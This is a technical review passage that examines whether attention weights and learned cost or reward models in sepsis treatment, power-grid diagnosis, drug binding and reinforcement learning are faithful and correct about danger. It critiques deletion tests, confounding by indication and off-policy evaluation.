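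How a model responds to a zero also depends on its training. Rosnati and Fortuin (2021), in *MGP-AttTCN*, built a sepsis predictor that reads 25 hourly steps and fills the start of shorter records with zeros. Its training data therefore included all-zero hours near the start but never near the end, where its attention is usually highest. Zeroing the highest-weighted hours would produce unfamiliar inputs more often than zeroing random hours, making the attention weights look more faithful than they are.

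Researchers have three main ways to reduce the problem, and each one changes what the test measures.

Realistic replacement fills the deleted window with values that could have been there. The simplest version takes real values from another patient, but the resulting combination may be unrealistic, such as a stable patient's dose beside a failing patient's blood pressure. A generator that takes the surrounding windows into account can produce more realistic combinations, but a very good one will largely restore what the analyst deleted. If blood pressure was low before and after the window, the generator will fill in low blood pressure, and the predicted cost will hardly change even if the model relied on the window.

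Another approach is retraining. The analyst deletes the high-weight steps from the training data too and trains a new model, so the gaps are no longer unlike anything in its training data. But the new model may rely on steps that the original ignored. Retraining therefore shows whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, but not what the original model used.

The last method is training with masks. The developers hide random steps during the original training and mark them as missing, and the analyst later deletes steps using the same mark. The analyst can therefore use the same model throughout, and that model has already been trained on inputs with gaps. Applying this method to a finished model requires training it further. The gaps in training also have to resemble those in the test. A model trained with one step in ten missing may still produce odd outputs when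 three in a row are missing.

### Faithful for one output and not for another

The most complete deletion test of attention over time published in 2026 is in an electrical engineering paper, *Multi-resolution perceiver-based residual attention for explainable fault diagnosis in power transmission systems* (Wani, Abinaya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on voltages and currents from a simulated power grid to predict the type of fault and the line it occurred on from 256 time steps. They zeroed the 10% of steps with the highest attention weights, about 26 steps, and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random 10% and the lowest 10%.

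| Steps zeroed | Fault type correct | Average confidence | Location correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.50% | 86.35% | 97.05% |
| Highest 10% | 90.72% | 75.31% | 96.61% |
| Random 10% | 93.52% | 80.49% | 95.88% |
| Lowest 10% | 93.67% | 80.47% | 96.02% |

The weights pass the deletion test for fault type but fail it for location. Zeroing the high-weight steps lowered fault-type accuracy by 6.78 percentage points, compared with 3.98 for random steps. For location, zeroing the high-weight steps did less harm than either of the other two deletions. Wani and colleagues conclude that the weights are causally grounded and faithful, but their location results don't support this. Both outputs used the same weights, so an analyst who calls such weights faithful has to say which output they mean.

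Neither result is as firm as the percentages suggest. The percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 679 windows. Counted that way, zeroing the high-weight steps lost 46 correct fault types, while zeroing random steps lost 27. For correct locations, the losses were 3 and 8. A difference of five windows could easily be luck. The difference of 19 is more convincing, but the researchers report no spread across random draws or training runs for this test, although they trained the model with three random seeds for their main results.

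The paper describes the test windows as containing faults, but elsewhere it reports only 81 such windows in the test data. If the 679 windows are the whole test set, nearly nine in ten contain no fault, and the experiment mostly measures whether zeroing makes a healthy line look faulty. It could well do so, because a run of zeroed steps resembles a brief loss of voltage, a classic sign of a fault. The resemblance arises because each channel's average is set to zero, and an alternating voltage averages close to zero anyway.

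The pattern of the deletions matters too. The model's attention is concentrated around steps 125 to 130, when the simulated fault begins, with smaller peaks near steps 40 and 220. Deleting the steps with the highest weights therefore probably leaves a few long gaps, while random deletion leaves up to 26 short ones. The model's first layers detect sharp local changes and may work less well with many short gaps, which could explain why random deletion harmed the location output more. Deleting random blocks of the same lengths as the long gaps would have been a fairer comparison.

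Zeroing the lowest-weighted steps also did as much damage as zeroing random ones. So at best the weights separate the top tenth of steps from the rest, and a pale region on the heat map may matter as much as an average one. This is partly because the model passes on its full description of every step and adds an attention-weighted copy, so a step with almost no weight can still affect the prediction.

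### A comparison that could hardly fail

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested a model that forecasts the next value of 37 measurements in intensive care, such as sodium or heart rate. Its attention is spread over the measurements' most recent values instead of over time. The researchers set the three highest weights to zero, rescaled the others and measured the squared error of the forecasts. The error rose by 0.0417, from about 0.002. Doing the same to the three lowest weights changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

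This experiment erases attention weights but leaves the measurements in the input. Erasing the three lowest weights was almost certain to have little effect, because removing weights that are already close to zero hardly changes a weighted sum, whatever the model has learned. Erasing the weights of three measurements chosen at random would have been a more informative comparison.

The large effect of erasing the top three measurements is also ambiguous because the erasure probably produces attention weights unlike any that occurred in training. In one case of high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, the model put 84% of its attention on creatinine and 91% on the top three measurements combined. Erasing those three leaves 9%, so the rescaling multiplies every remaining weight by about eleven.

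The errors suggest this happened. The model starts from the last measured value and adds a correction, so losing information alone should not make its forecast much worse than repeating that value. But the squared error for blood oxygen saturation rose about 130-fold. Joshi and Hauskrecht could check how much of the increase was artificial by comparing the altered model with a forecast that repeats the last value.

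### Deletions that raise the score and deletions that lower it

Liu, Le and Chua (2026), in *3DICE*, recorded the direction of the change as well as its size. Their model predicts whether a drug binds to a protein, and it gives attention weights to the drug's atoms and the protein's building blocks, called residues. The quantity they tracked was

Δm = (z₊ − z₋) after deletion − (z₊ − z₋) before deletion,

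where z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for "binds" and "does not bind". A negative Δm means that the deletion made binding look less likely. They deleted the atoms or residues with the most attention, a few at a time, in 512 pairs that bind and 512 that do not, and compared the results with random deletion.

In pairs that bind, deleting high-attention drug atoms or protein residues lowered the model's binding score more than random deletion did. In pairs that do not bind, deleting high-attention residues raised the score faster than random deletion. Deleting high-attention atoms from these pairs had no more effect than deleting random ones, so attention to the drug was informative only for pairs that bind.

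A cost model's attention weights could similarly identify the decisive windows in unsafe trajectories but not in safe ones. An analyst who tested only unsafe trajectories would miss this. Pooling both kinds can also hide it if the analyst averages signed changes in predicted cost, because decreases from deletions in unsafe trajectories can cancel increases from deletions in safe ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared the weights with the residues that celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, is known to touch on the protein. The highest peak was close to one of these residues, but another was not among the main peaks. Similar regions of the protein also had high attention in an example that did not bind. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention shows what the model focuses on, and that any claim about a physical binding site needs separate evidence.

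### Attention that runs opposite to deletion

In a study of gene expression, attention weights contradicted the deletion results. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, trained an attention-based network to distinguish 39 people with ADHD from 37 without it, using the activity of genes in their blood. To measure how much the model depended on a gene, Ali shuffled that gene's values among the participants, a form of replacement with real values, and recorded how much the model's accuracy fell.

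Across 475 genes, the rank correlation between attention and this measure was −0.35, so genes with more attention tended to matter less. Among each method's top 100 genes, it was −0.57, but this may be weaker evidence than the correlation across all 475 genes, which is not affected by selecting top genes. If the −0.57 covers every gene on either list, two unrelated rankings would give about −0.58, because a gene near the top of one ranking is usually ordinary in the other.

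More seriously, the model may not have learned anything. Its accuracy score (the chance that it ranks a random person with ADHD above a random person without it) was 0.644. When Ali shuffled the diagnoses so that there was nothing to learn, models averaged 0.613, a difference well within chance. When a model has so little skill, the estimated importance of any one gene is mostly noise. Importance estimates from SHAP, another method based on replacing values, had a correlation of only 0.27 with those from shuffling.

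However, noise alone should push a correlation towards zero, and −0.35 is far from zero with 475 genes. Ali suggests that attention may have tracked something technical, such as the total amount of genetic material in a sample or the number of connections a gene had in the network. Attention in a cost model could similarly track the number of blood tests in a window. The study is good evidence that attention can be systematically misleading, but poor evidence about how often this happens in models that work.

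For each of seven genes that earlier research had linked to the condition, Ali also set the gene to zero and retrained the model from scratch. None of the deletions clearly lowered accuracy, and two raised it. Because the model performed close to chance, this result can't show whether the genes don't matter or the model failed to learn how they relate to the condition.

### Randomising actions in reinforcement learning

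Researchers who study agents in simulators can avoid unnatural inputs. They let the agent play up to a certain step, make it act at random for a while, return control to it, and measure how much reward it loses. The inputs stay natural because the agent could have taken the random actions itself, and the simulator computes their actual consequences.

Three methods look for the critical steps in an episode. EDGE (2021) trains a separate model to predict the episode's final reward and extracts the steps that matter most to that prediction. StateMask (2023) trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether the agent acts normally or at random. The mask learns to randomise steps without changing the final reward, so the steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by giving the mask the agent's reward plus a small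 bonus for every step it randomises.

To compare methods, Cheng and colleagues use a fidelity score introduced with StateMask. The analyst finds the stretch of l steps with the highest average importance in a trajectory of L steps, randomises the actions there, and calculates

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the average change in reward and d_max is the largest change possible. Suppose the stretch is 10 steps out of 100. If randomising it costs 30% of the possible reward, the score is log(0.3) − log(0.1), or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If it costs 10%, the score is 0, because a tenth of the steps accounted for a tenth of the reward. The second term keeps a method from scoring well just by selecting a longer stretch.

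Cheng and colleagues calculated the score on 500 trajectories in each of eight tasks, including simulated robots, driving and network defence, and repeated this with three random seeds. Their mask and the original StateMask scored about the same, and both did better than randomly chosen steps in every task. The result is solid, but the test slightly favours the masks because it uses random actions, as their training did.

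The comparison did not include attention weights, but it could have, since the score requires only an importance value for every step. An analyst could apply the score to the Preference Transformer's weights for the ant in the maze to find out whether the spikes occur at moments when a wrong move would keep the ant from reaching its goal.

The selected steps also helped improve agents in at least some tasks. Cheng and colleagues resumed training agents from these critical states, mixed with ordinary starting points. In the driving task, this raised the average reward from 10.30 to 17.03, compared with 11.72 when they chose the states at random. For a one-legged hopping robot, the two choices gave 3,664 and 3,649, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

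Deleting a step from a cost model's input tests whether the model's score depends on that step, while randomising the agent's action at that step tests whether the action changes the outcome. The second test is close to the definition of a safety-critical state, particularly if the analyst counts collisions instead of lost reward. The two results can disagree and both be correct. For example, a car that drives smoothly over a narrow bridge may get a low and steady predicted cost, with no step standing out in the attention weights, even though random steering there would be disastrous.

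Hospitals cannot randomise vasopressor doses to see which patients die, so this test cannot be run on sepsis patients. An analyst could run it in a learned simulation of patients, but the result would depend on how well the simulation predicts the effects of treatments that doctors avoided.

### Clinical records with known answers

Researchers have mostly used weaker tests for attention over time in models of medical records. RETAIN is an influential model that weights both the time steps in a patient's record and the measurements within each step. Rosnati and Fortuin explain that it computes these weights with recurrent networks that run backwards through the record, then applies them to a simple description of each step. This is an advantage over the Constraint Transformer because each weighted description covers only one step, without the patient's history mixed in.

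Rosnati and Fortuin borrowed from this design for their own sepsis predictor, which also has weights for time steps and for measurements. Removing the weights for time steps made no significant difference to the model's accuracy when they used their own, more realistic definition of which patients had sepsis. They also showed a clinician the weights for one patient, and the clinician found them plausible. The researchers argue that the weights help people interpret the model even when they don't improve its predictions.

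That conclusion doesn't follow, because plausible weights can still misrepresent the model. The ablation doesn't refute the weights either. A model built without time-step weights may do just as well by other means, even if the model that had them depended on them heavily. Rosnati and Fortuin had a trained model with readable weights and thousands of patients, and a deletion test would have shown whether that model depended on its weights.

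Simulated records allow a stricter test, because the researcher decides which observations determine the outcome. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2020) used such records in *What Went Wrong and When?* to test their new method, FIT, which scores an observation by how much it shifts a model's prediction. FIT uses a generator to replace the measurements it treats as unobserved with realistic values. They found that FIT identified the important observations better than the alternatives they tried, including RETAIN's attention weights.

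RETAIN's attention weights explain only RETAIN, but FIT explained a different model, so the comparison is indirect. If RETAIN learned the simulated rule less well than that model, its weights would point to the wrong observations even if they described RETAIN perfectly. Because FIT can explain any model, a fair test would apply it to RETAIN and compare the two explanations of the same predictions.

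### A test for the sepsis cost model

Fang and colleagues published no deletion test of the Constraint Transformer, but the studies above show fairly precisely what one would need.

Ali's results show that deleting steps or inputs can reveal little about a model that performs near chance. The analyst should therefore first confirm that the cost model separates doctors' trajectories from violating ones for patients who were not in its training data.

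The analyst should then delete the one, two and three highest-weighted windows from ten-window trajectories, removing the vital signs, test results and doses together. A second round should remove only the doses. If the predicted cost depends on a window's vital signs but not on its dose, the attention peak reflects how ill the patient was, and a hospital should not treat it as evidence about the treatment. The analyst should report results separately for doctors' trajectories and violating trajectories, and for patients with sudden dose changes and patients who declined slowly on steady treatment.

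The hardest part is finding a replacement for each deleted window. Real windows from other patients are safer than windows from the generator that Fang and colleagues already have. The cost model learned to assign high costs to that generator's output, so a generated window could raise the predicted cost merely because it has the generator's quirks. For each deleted window, the analyst would look for other patients with similar windows before and after it, and use the one in between. Using twenty different donors per deletion would average out odd matches.

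Before relying on the results, the analyst should train a separate classifier to distinguish patched records from untouched ones. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the patches are too unnatural to use. It is also worth training a second version of the cost model with random windows masked, then repeating the test on it with masks instead of donors. If the two methods give different results, the outcome depends on the choice of replacement and does not support a conclusion about the weights.

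Random windows are the minimum comparison, in blocks of the same length as the high-weight ones. Several other choices would show whether the weights add anything to simpler information:

- the windows with the lowest weights
- the most recent windows, because attention may simply favour the end of the record
- the windows with the largest change in dose, which anyone can find without a model
- the windows with the highest step costs
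- the windows where wₜ(cₜ − C) is furthest from zero, which combines the weight with the step cost

Weights can differ between training runs, so the analyst should train the entire system, including the generator of violating trajectories, at least ten times from different random seeds. If high-weight and random windows were equally important, deleting the high-weight ones would have the larger effect in nine or more of ten runs only about 1% of the time. With three runs, it would have the larger effect in all three 12.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

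The test should include cases where the window that determines the label is known. The analyst could take records of stable patients, insert a tenfold jump in vasopressor dose at a random window, label those trajectories as violating, and train the same architecture to tell them from unaltered records. The analyst could then count how often the highest attention weight falls on the altered window, which would happen 10% of the time by chance if there are ten windows. The analyst should also count how often it falls one window late, since the model's representation of each window includes information from earlier ones.

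The criteria for failure have to be fixed before anyone sees the results. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

- Replacing the high-weight windows changes the predicted cost less than twice as much as replacing random ones, or changes it more than random in fewer than nine of the ten runs. The power-grid model would miss the first limit even for fault type, where its ratio was 1.7.
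- The most recent windows, or those with the largest change in dose, do as well as the high-weight ones. The weights might then be faithful, but the heat map would add nothing to a rule that a nurse could apply by eye.
- In violating trajectories, replacing the window with the highest weight raises the predicted cost in more than one case in ten. A reader who took the peak as a warning would then too often be looking at a window that made the patient seem safer.
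- The model detects the planted dose jumps reliably, but its highest weight falls on the right window less than half the time.

If the weights failed only for slowly declining patients, the hospital could still show them for other patients, as long as it could tell the two groups apart when the model makes its prediction. If the weights failed overall but the step costs or wₜ(cₜ − C) passed, the developers should plot whichever passed instead. Both come from numbers the model already calculates, so the change would need almost no extra computation.

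## Evidence on whether the cost model is right about danger

If the Constraint Transformer passed every part of that test, a hospital would know that the predicted cost depends on the windows with the highest attention weights, but not whether anything dangerous happened in them. Whether the model is right about danger depends on what it learned from its training data, and researchers can check that only where they know the real rule or outcome.

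### What a model learns from doctors' records

Fang and colleagues trained their cost model to give low costs to doctors' trajectories and high costs to generated ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common form of this procedure, in which the constraint is a classifier that separates the states an expert visits from those a reward-seeking agent visits. Such a classifier learns what experts don't do, which matches what is dangerous only if experts avoid exactly what is dangerous and the other data differ from theirs in no other way.

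Both conditions are doubtful in intensive care. In the records that Fang and colleagues used, doctors gave more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor in 2.27% of cases and changed the dose by more than 0.75 between time points in 2.45%. The paper counts both as unsafe. If the windows containing these doses are among the demonstrations, training lowers the cost the model assigns to them. Doctors also avoid many harmless treatments because of local custom, fashion or a drug's price, and the classifier cannot distinguish these from treatments that doctors avoid because they kill patients.

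Another problem is that the generated trajectories labelled "violating" are ones in which the simulated patient was supposed to do unusually well. Fang and colleagues set their generator to produce trajectories with a high total reward, reasoning that an agent may have to break constraints to earn more than the experts did. But the reward in this task measures the patient's condition.

The reasoning makes sense on a grid, where an agent can reach its goal sooner by crossing forbidden squares. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is valid if the expert is globally optimal, meaning that no safe trajectory earns more reward than the expert's. Suppose replacing a stretch of the expert's trajectory with other actions would earn more reward, counting the best safe continuation afterwards. If every step of the replacement were safe, the replacement and its continuation would form a safe trajectory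 that beats the expert's, which is impossible. So at least one step of the replacement must be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the expert to be exactly optimal in practice.

In medicine, this requirement conflicts with researchers' reason for training a treatment policy, which is that they believe doctors' decisions can be improved. If they are right, some of the higher-reward trajectories are better treatment, and the cost model learns to classify them as dangerous. If doctors already treat patients as well as is safely possible, the policy has nothing to improve. The best defence is that the reward may miss some harms, such as organ damage that appears after discharge, so a high-reward trajectory could still be unsafe. But that defence needs evidence that the generated trajectories contain those harms.

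Even where the proof applies, it shows only that the stretch contains an unsafe step, not which one. Zhang and colleagues train their model to raise the average cost of the whole stretch. This approach works well in their tasks because many steps in such stretches are unsafe. The quality of the generated data matters too. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) warns that some badly learned trajectories harm constraint learning as a whole.

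### A harmless corridor

Safety labels look like more direct evidence, since someone has actually marked what went wrong. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator labels a segment of a trajectory unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Suppose a robot has to pass through a corridor to reach a room with an open stairwell. The corridor is harmless. It appears in 100 segments, and in 60 of them the robot goes on to fall down the stairs. The method estimates the probability that a state is safe as

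p = d_g / (d_g + d_b),

where d_g and d_b measure how often the state occurs in segments labelled safe and unsafe. For the corridor, p is 40/(40 + 60) = 0.4. The method marks every state below 0.5 as unsafe, so it marks the corridor.

The labels contain enough information to avoid this mistake. A segment is labeled safe only if every step in it was safe, so any one of the 40 safe segments proves that the corridor is harmless, provided the evaluator makes no errors. The method loses this information by simplifying the probability that a segment is unsafe. The exact probability is 1 − Πpₜ, where pₜ is the probability that step t is safe. In long segments the product approaches zero, which makes training unstable, so Chirra and colleagues use Π(1 − pₜ) instead, the probability that every step is unsafe. Training then pushes the model to rate every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe.

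They expect more data or shorter segments to shrink the error, but only shorter segments will. With more data from the same robot, p stays at 0.4, because 600 unsafe segments and 400 safe ones give the same ratio. If cutting each segment in half separates the corridor from the stairwell in 45 of the 60 unsafe cases, the corridor appears in 15 unsafe segments and 85 safe ones, and p rises to 0.85.

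With a perfect evaluator, the method can mark safe states as unsafe, but it never misses an unsafe state, because unsafe states never occur in segments labeled safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the limit on the true cost, assuming that the feedback covers every state. False alarms therefore do limited harm in training, where they make the robot too cautious. They do more harm when someone uses the scores to judge which places are dangerous. The corridor would be an especially convincing false alarm because it is right next to the stairwell.

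Hospital outcomes don't provide even this one-sided guarantee. If the label is survival, a reckless dose that the patient survives counts as part of a safe trajectory. A treatment that doctors reserve for the sickest patients has the same problem as the corridor. For example, ventilators could appear mostly in the records of patients who died, even if they saved every ventilated patient who survived.

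### Limits, preferences and points of no return

Even flawless, unlimited demonstrations may not determine the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem of inferring the reward when the constraints are known. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, with a reward of 0, and action B, with a reward of 2, and gets a bonus for varying its choices. Without a constraint, it would choose B 88% of the time. A constraint caps B at 75%, so it chooses B 75% of the time.

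The capped agent would behave the same way if B were worth 5, or any value above about 1.1. An agent with no cap would also choose B 75% of the time if B were worth 1.1. The behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the agent strongly prefers B but is limited by a cap, or only mildly prefers it. The difference matters when the cap changes. If it rises to 90%, the original capped agent moves to 88%, while the uncapped agent stays at 75%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that learned rewards must match the true reward up to a constant to carry over reliably to new environments and new limits.

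The same example shows how inferring constraints can go wrong when the assumed reward is wrong. Most methods take the reward as known, so an analyst who assumes that B is worth 2 and sees an expert choose it 75% of the time will infer a cap. If B is worth only 1.1 to the expert, there is no cap, and the analyst has mistaken a mild preference for a danger. The researchers' reward for a sepsis patient is bound to leave out some of what doctors care about, such as sparing the patient discomfort. A doctor's reluctance to cause discomfort could then appear in the cost model as a safety limit.

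Even when the assumed reward is correct, the learned constraint can cover more than the hazards themselves. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider an expert driving through a forest. The expert never drives at full speed one metre from a tree, because the car could not stop in time, so the constraint covers that state as well as the trees. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the method recovers all the states from which a crash is inevitable.

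The proof relies on the classifier described above. The ideal classifier gives each state the score log(ρ_agent / ρ_expert), where ρ_agent and ρ_expert are how often the unconstrained agent and the expert visit that state. The score is infinite wherever the agent goes and the expert never does. A safe expert never enters a state from which a crash is inevitable, and the proof assumes that the expert visits every other state at least sometimes. In tests with a simulated car, the learned region resembled the true one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places that their roughly 200 tasks covered poorly.

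The region depends on how fast the car can turn and brake, so a constraint learned from a sluggish car makes an agile one too cautious. Similarly, a patient with internal bleeding may be past saving in a hospital that needs two hours to arrange surgery, but not in one that needs twenty minutes. The records used for the Constraint Transformer all come from one hospital in Boston.

This result also changes what a high cost would mean. If a safety-critical state is one where the next action changes the chance of serious harm, then a state where a crash is already inevitable is not safety-critical, but the state just before it is. A cost model that worked exactly as Qadri and colleagues describe would therefore give its highest scores when it was too late to prevent the crash. The proof doesn't apply as it stands to intensive care, because doctors' records include patients who passed the point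 of no return and died.

### Tests against known rules

In a simulator, researchers can write the true safety rule, hide it from the model, and then compare what the model learned with that rule. Zhang and colleagues did this in four mazes with hidden obstacles. They divided the area that was both flagged and unsafe by the total area that was flagged or unsafe, so a perfect map would score 1. Their method averaged 0.707, and two earlier methods averaged 0.425 and 0.379. If the flagged and unsafe regions are the same size, a score of 0.707 means that each covers about 83% of the other. The sizes can differ, because the researchers flagged the highest-scoring 15% of positions in every maze. In a maze where only 10% of positions were unsafe, even a perfect ranking would score 0.67.

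They also used the learned maps to plan routes. Routes spent 8.0% of their time in unsafe territory in the maze with the best map (0.815) and 4.2% in the maze with the worst map (0.590), although the second figure varied a lot between training runs. With the true maps, the figures were 0% and 1.8%. A map's overall accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how safe its routes are, presumably because a few errors along an attractive shortcut matter more than many errors in places the routes never go.

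Danger to a patient depends on what happened earlier, unlike the fixed obstacles in a maze. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested reward models on rules that also depend on the past. In one task, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key in another zone. The researchers trained the models on only the total reward of each trajectory and held back the rewards of single steps for checking. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over ten training runs.

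| Model | Error in trajectory total | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier steps | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that adds up step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts the total directly has the lowest error on totals. The researchers derived step rewards from it by taking the change in its predicted total from one step to the next. These were hardly better than the step rewards from the model without memory, whose error on totals was more than twenty times higher. The figure of 0.010 has a standard error of 0.008, so a few bad training runs may account for much of it. But the pattern recurred in a harder task, in which a spacecraft had to land, take off again and hover. The same type of model predicted totals best, yet agents trained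 on its step rewards almost never learned to hover, while agents trained with the last model in the table reliably learned to.

None of these models uses attention. A cost model with attention can also raise a step's cost and lower its weight, or the reverse, without changing the total, so there is little reason to expect it to find the right steps more easily. Reporting only how well it separates safe trajectories from unsafe ones is equivalent to reporting only the table's middle column.

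A learned reward can be accurate on trajectories and still encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories, which a program made using the true reward. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one.

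| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every training trajectory brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. In those data, distance to the mouth and position along the front-to-back axis were almost interchangeable, and the model learned to use position. It therefore gave even more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The fault was in the learned reward, under which the agents' behaviour scored higher than that of agents trained on the true reward (277 against 124). *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a simpler case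 from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, and the two can't be told apart during training.

Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how the reward responds to small changes in each input, to find out why the reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The maps showed that the reward rose slightly with joint speed, and spinning made that speed very large. This diagnosis helped because the researchers already knew that joint speed should not matter. Without that knowledge, they might have concluded from the same maps that speed was important to the task.

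Hiding information from the reward model did even more harm. When it could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent with the same limited view but the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Hospital records have many such gaps. A doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks grey and confused. If nobody records those signs, a cost model has to be fitted to the decision using only what is in the record.

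### Sicker patients get higher doses

The best-known medical example of this problem is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than made up for their added risk. The rule was correct for patients who got that treatment, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of readable rules. Those rules were a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, even though the model was wrong about danger.

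Vasopressors can produce the opposite error, because the sickest patients get the highest doses. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Dose | Number | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | Low | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Moderately ill | High | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Severely ill | Low | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Severely ill | High | 150 | 75 | 50% |

The high dose lowers mortality in both groups. But of the 250 patients who got it, 83 died (33%), compared with 100 of the other 750 (13%). A model that cannot distinguish moderately ill patients from severely ill ones will rate high doses as dangerous. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment is also a cause of the outcome. Adding severity to the model solves the problem in this example, but real records only partly capture severity.

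In intensive care data, a high cost can mean that the patient is likely to die or that the treatment makes death more likely. Fang and colleagues write that the rise in mortality with predicted cost often comes from poor medical decisions, and conclude that the cost reflects the quality of decision-making. Severity of illness could explain the rise equally well. Fang and colleagues also report that the cost no longer tracked mortality properly once they removed the attention layer. The layer therefore seems to help the cost track something related to survival, but that could also be severity.

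Estimates of how well a treatment policy would work have the same weakness. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) advise readers to ask whether the system had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, and how much of the data bears on the new policy. The second question matters because a handful of patients can determine the result of importance sampling, a common method that reweights past patients by how likely the new policy would have been to treat them as their doctors did. Each patient's weight is a product of one ratio per window, so a ratio of 2 in each of ten windows gives a weight of 1,024, while a ratio of one half in each gives about 0.001.

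Fang and colleagues compared ten sepsis policies in this way. The policy trained with the Constraint Transformer came first by weighted importance sampling, scoring −3.51, while choosing treatments at random scored −3.84. The same policy came last by the doubly robust estimator, which combines the reweighting with a learned model of outcomes. It scored −3.08, while giving every patient the maximum dose came second with −0.19. Fang and colleagues emphasise the first result, but neither evaluation can establish that any of these policies is safe, because the two rankings contradict each other and the second puts the maximum dose for everyone near the top.

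### Danger defined by outcomes

Other researchers use patient deaths to identify danger instead of treating doctors' behaviour as the standard of safety. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. This is the medical counterpart of the region Qadri and colleagues describe, but Fatemi and colleagues also score the treatments that lead to a dead-end.

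They train a network to estimate a quantity Q_D for each state and treatment. The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the estimate assumes the best possible treatment from the next step on. In theory, −Q_D is then the lowest achievable probability of death after giving this treatment now. At a dead-end, every treatment has a Q_D of −1. A treatment with a Q_D of −0.8 leaves at most a 20% chance of survival. They prove that a policy is secure, in their sense, if it never chooses a treatment with a probability above 1 + Q_D, so it should choose this one at most 20% of the time. A second network estimates the chance of reaching recovery, as a check on the first.

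This definition is much closer to the danger claim than anything a classifier learns from doctors' habits, because it refers to death and separates the danger of the patient's state from the danger of the treatment. If the best treatment in a state has a Q_D of −0.1 and the one the doctor chose has −0.6, the choice was dangerous. If every treatment scores close to −1, the patient was in danger but the choice hardly mattered.

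Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 1,881 of whom died. They considered 25 treatments, combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressor. In the held-out data, their stricter "red" threshold flagged more than 12% of treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. That small rate still produces many false alarms because the held-out data contained 2,660 patients who survived and only 282 who died. If each patient had one treatment to judge at that point, about 34 flags would be correct and 16, or about a third of the total, would be false.

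The red threshold was also far from the theoretical value for a dead-end. In a toy maze with known dead-ends, a threshold of −0.7 separated them from most other states. For patients, the researchers chose −0.25 because it gave the best balance of false positives and false negatives. Taken literally, that means a 25% chance of death under the best treatment, which is a serious risk but not a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn that even red flags should not be treated as exact dead-ends.

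The researchers' causal claim is less well supported than their predictions. The estimated values fell sharply 4 to 8 hours before a patient's first flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends, and they note that the network rated other treatments much higher. But doctors also increase these treatments when they see a patient getting worse, and four-hour windows are too coarse to show whether the decline or the increase came first. The higher ratings come from the same network, which had to extrapolate wherever doctors had rarely tried the alternative.

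Fatemi and colleagues compared 74 of the patients who died with 77 survivors around the first flag, to show that the two groups were not simply different from the start. Before the flag, the groups had similar values and SOFA scores. This rules out large differences in what the record contains, but not in what the doctors saw at the bedside.

Decisions to stop treatment create another problem. Fatemi and colleagues count the last record before an expected death as the terminal state, even when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. In one case they examined, the notes include a discussion of moving the patient to comfort measures only. A network trained on such records may learn to recognise patients whose doctors were about to stop treatment. If doctors always stop treatment in a certain state, everyone in that state dies, and the data cannot show whether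 anyone could have survived. A hospital that used the resulting flags to decide when to stop treatment would make the predictions come true. The researchers write that nobody should use the system on its own to withhold treatment. They also acknowledge that they didn't validate it on another hospital's data and left the causal questions to later work.

### Danger defined by medical limits

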